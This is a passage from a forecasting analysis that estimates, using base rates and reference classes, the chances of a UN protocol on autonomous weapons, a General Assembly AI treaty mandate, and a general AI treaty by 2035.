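For the second stage, the rule of succession gives 1/12, or 8%. The estimate is slightly higher than that because the ten issues leave out blocks that governments soon overcame. For example, the parties failed to agree on the revised mines protocol in 1995 but adopted it the following year.

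The estimate depends most on the legal form. If the experts were certain to agree on a text, the overall chance would rise only to 7%, whereas a 50% chance that nobody blocks a binding form would raise it to 21%. Russia's position looks firm. Løvold reports that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so more skilful chairing in Geneva would probably not have been enough. A new US president will not take office until January 2029, after the deadline.

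Growing support among other governments should change the estimate very little. By August 2026, 66 of the CCW's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate based on the existing text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), but one or two opponents still blocked a negotiating mandate that November.

The chance is higher if a treaty adopted in any forum counts. Suppose supporters have a 15% chance of organising a conference outside the CCW in time, and that conference has a 50% chance of adopting a treaty by the end of 2028. That adds about 7 percentage points and brings the total to 11%. The experts' 2028 deadline makes supporters less likely to leave the CCW early, because it gives cautious governments a reason to wait.

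### A negotiating mandate from the Global Dialogue by the end of 2030

The Dialogue counts as having led to a treaty mandate if the General Assembly tells a body to write a binding text on AI and its decision draws on the Dialogue's work. The closest past cases are the annual forums on the internet, forests, oceans and migration. In a combined 81 years, only one of their subjects got a treaty mandate, which was oceans in 2015. The total excludes the oceans forum's years after that.

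If each year counts as one case, the yearly rate is (1 + 1)/(81 + 2), or 2.4%. The chance over four years is then 1 − e^(−0.096), or 9%. A reasonable range for the four-year chance is 2% to 18%. The low end uses half the uncorrected rate of 1 in 81, and the high end uses double the 2.4% rate.

Some features of the Dialogue favour a mandate. Its second round must seek common understandings between governments, and the September 2027 review will give them an occasion to act. But the resolution that created it does not mention a treaty, and the United States rejects global governance of AI. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue that "any future agreement" must be "worthy of global trust" (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). This is weak evidence, because a Secretary-General cannot grant a mandate. In 2023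 he urged states to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Creutz, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026), but they have not done so. These considerations roughly cancel out, so 9% is still a reasonable estimate.

The yearly rate affects the estimate most, and it depends mainly on whether a group of governments is willing to force a vote. The wording of the forecast question also matters, because an AI mandate could bypass the Dialogue, as the cybercrime mandate bypassed its expert group. If any mandate for a general AI treaty counts, a rate of about 4% a year fits better, and the chance by the end of 2030 is 15%.

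### A general AI treaty by the end of 2035

The event to forecast is that states adopt a binding treaty, negotiated in a UN body, that covers either AI across many uses or the most capable AI systems. A treaty only on autonomous weapons would not count, and neither would the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The table combines the 4% yearly rate with the survival estimate for UN negotiations, assuming that any mandate comes mid-year.

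| Year of mandate | Chance of a mandate that year | Chance of finishing by the end of 2035 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.0% | 81% | 3.2% |
| 2028 | 3.8% | 62% | 2.4% |
| 2029 | 3.7% | 62% | 2.3% |
| 2030 | 3.5% | 62% | 2.2% |
| 2031 | 3.4% | 29% | 1.0% |
| 2032 | 3.3% | 29% | 0.9% |
| 2033–35 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **30.7%** | | **12.0%** |

An AI mandate would probably pass despite US opposition. Applying the factor for contested mandates to the third column lowers the total to 7%. But some states voted against four of the eight mandates used for the survival estimate, so the full adjustment would partly double-count the opposition. An estimate of about 10% allows for this.

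The estimate depends most on the rate at which states grant mandates. A rate of 2% a year gives a total chance of 6%, and a rate of 8% gives 22%. Combining the 2% rate with the adjustment for opposition gives 4%, so the range is 4% to 22%. Timing also matters, since mandates granted by the end of 2030 account for more than four-fifths of the 12% estimate.

### The same question with other reference classes

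Two other sets of cases are defensible for the 2035 question, and they give very different answers.

The scientific panel resembles the UN's disarmament expert groups because governments asked it to study a subject without mentioning an agreement. States adopted treaties on two of the 39 disarmament subjects of this kind, so the rule of succession gives a 3/41, or 7%, chance of a treaty. This estimate needs no adjustment for time because disarmament treaties have come within eight years of the first expert report.

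A forecaster can also compare the panel with the UN's other standing scientific panels. Five of those panels began work on subjects that had no treaty, and states later adopted treaties on three of them. The five panels spent a combined 49 years without a treaty on their subject. The yearly rate is (3 + 1)/(49 + 2), or 7.8%, which gives a 51% chance of a treaty over nine years.

| Reference class | Why it fits | Chance by the end of 2035 |
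|---|---|---|
| Disarmament studies that mentioned no agreement | Same kind of task | 7% |
| Annual forums, then UN negotiations | Same kind of process | 10% after adjustment |
| Standing scientific panels | Same kind of body | 51% |

This is the reference class problem: AI belongs to all three classes, and there is no formula for deciding which similarity matters most. The panels deserve the least weight because the list of them is short and probably favours successes. Without the climate panel, the figure for the panels is still 44%. Giving the panels a weight of one-tenth and splitting the rest equally between the other two classes gives 13%, well within the range of 4% to 22%.

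A weighted average can still depend heavily on one class. Guest estimated how long an AI agreement would take from five classes of past agreements, whose average negotiating times ranged from 2.9 to 9.4 years, and got a weighted average of 4.5 years. The longest time came from agreements that let international inspectors check richer countries' nuclear material, and leaving them out lowers the weighted average to 3.3 years. The five classes also overlap and, like the studies of how long negotiations take, leave out talks that failed.

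A forecaster should write down the reference classes and their weights before calculating the rates, to avoid choosing the class that gives a preferred answer. If the rates differ widely between classes, the forecaster should publish a wide range.

### Reasons to depart from the record

The main argument for a higher estimate is that AI is improving much faster than the subjects of most earlier treaties changed. It has already caused serious incidents, and public alarm could make governments act sooner. Guest calls the point at which alarm makes extreme measures possible a "risk awareness moment". If such a moment led to serious talks between the United States and China, as in roughly 40% of cases, Guest expected a signed agreement about four years after the moment, with a likely range of two to eight, unless a catastrophe came first. The pandemic agreement shows that a shock can lead quickly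 to a mandate.

However, alarm might not lead to a UN treaty. Guest thought the most practical routes were a bilateral agreement or an informal pact among US allies followed by a treaty with China. Recent events fit this. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such deals could build trust for a wider treaty, but they also let the two countries manage some dangers without one.

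Great-power rivalry is the main reason to lower the estimate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes growing differences between the US and Chinese governments two months before they agreed on the incident channel. The United States opposes binding international rules, which gives other governments less reason to negotiate a treaty, since it might not cover most of the leading AI companies. They could still adopt one by vote, as they may do on tax. US opposition therefore lowers the chance of any treaty less than the chance of one that binds the United States.

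Many recent forecasts about AI were too low, but they concerned capabilities and revenue, which companies can raise by spending more on computing power and research, even if some competitors fail. A treaty requires governments to consent to limits, and under consensus a single refusal can block it. Faster progress can also make leading countries less willing to accept limits, because they have more to lose.

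Forecasts about treaties have more often been too optimistic than too pessimistic. The journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, who had covered the UN for nearly 20 years, thought a binding treaty on autonomous weapons was "very much within reach" after two days of UN talks (Goldberg, in *The UN has a rare shot at reducing the risks of AI*). Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, correctly thought negotiations might not begin until after 2026. Liu also doubted that the experts would resolve their differences, and they adopted a report in September 2026 only after removing much of what divided them.

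The arguments on both sides justify widening the range for 2035 but not moving the central estimate far from 10%. The 4% mandate rate already accounts for unusual attention to AI, and the adjustment for contested mandates accounts for US opposition.

### Existing forecasts

No public forecast covers exactly these questions. The closest are on Metaculus and on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. All date from July 2026 or earlier, before the US–China channel and the CCW's November decision.

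A 2021 Metaculus question asks whether the United States will sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031, whichever forum adopts it. It covers only signature, so it is not a forecast of whether states will adopt a ban. Two other Metaculus questions cover AI treaties in general. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will sign one, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) sets the stricter test of being party to one. Metaculus also has a question on a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires an enforced halt or cap, and very few people have traded on it.

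| Question | Forecast date | Chance | Implied yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US signs a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031 | Dec 2024 | 11% | 2% | crule |
| Same | Oct 2025 | 5% | 1% | Metaculus |
| US and China sign an AI treaty before 2035 | Dec 2024 | 58% | 9% | Metaculus |
| Same | Oct 2025 | 40% | 6% | Metaculus |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty by 2035 | Jul 2025 | 30% | 4% | Metaculus |
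| Same | Oct 2025 | 25% | 3% | Metaculus |
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | Mar 2026 | 23% | 3% | Manifold |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Jun 2026 | 9% | 4% | Metaculus |

On all three questions with forecasts from two dates, the later forecast is lower, which fits the pattern of early optimism about treaties. The later forecasts for agreements between the United States and China still imply rates of 3% to 6% a year, while the 10% estimate for a UN treaty by 2035 implies about 1% a year. Part of the difference is justified, because the forecasts would count a bilateral agreement, which is easier to conclude. But they also require both countries to take part, which a UN treaty does not. The later forecasts are probably still somewhat high, and their samples are small.

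New institutions look more likely than treaties. In July 2026, 86 forecasters gave a 35% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international organisation on AI safety before 2029, according to Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. They listed US opposition as the main factor against it and AI disasters as a factor in its favour. Governments can create such an organisation without a treaty, so its creation would only slightly raise the chance of a treaty.

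### Events that should change an estimate

Most of the changes below come from altering one input in the worked examples. The rest are judgements, so only their approximate size matters.

| Event | Estimate affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW experts work on a draft protocol in March 2027, and neither Russia nor the US objects | CCW protocol by 2028 | 4% | 15% |
| The experts' session ending in September 2027 produces no draft | CCW protocol by 2028 | 4% | 2% |
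| Governments call a treaty conference outside the CCW by mid-2027 | Autonomous weapons treaty anywhere by 2028 | 11% | 60% |
| The Dialogue's 2027 understandings mention a binding instrument | Mandate from the Dialogue by 2030 | 9% | 25% |
| The September 2027 review renews the Dialogue without a new task | Mandate from the Dialogue by 2030 | 9% | 5% |
| An AI incident causes many deaths in several countries | General treaty by 2035 | 10% | 15–20% |
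| The General Assembly mandates a general treaty by 2030, without opposition | General treaty by 2035 | 10% | 60% or more |
| The same, but major powers vote against | General treaty by 2035 | 10% | 35% |
| No mandate by the end of 2030 | General treaty by 2035 | 10% | 2% |

The 60% estimate for a conference outside the CCW is based on the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. All three conference processes finished within 16 months of starting, but supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may find it harder to agree on what to ban. An incident has a modest effect, because shocks were no more common in UN negotiations that finished than in those that stalled. Doubling the yearly chance of a mandate for the whole period would raise the 2035 estimate to about 20%, but public alarm usually fades sooner.

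Some prominent events should barely change the estimates. The General Assembly's December vote on Russia's AI draft is one, because the text supports further discussion and does not mention a treaty. Another summit declaration would also be weak evidence unless it asked a named body to start drafting binding rules.
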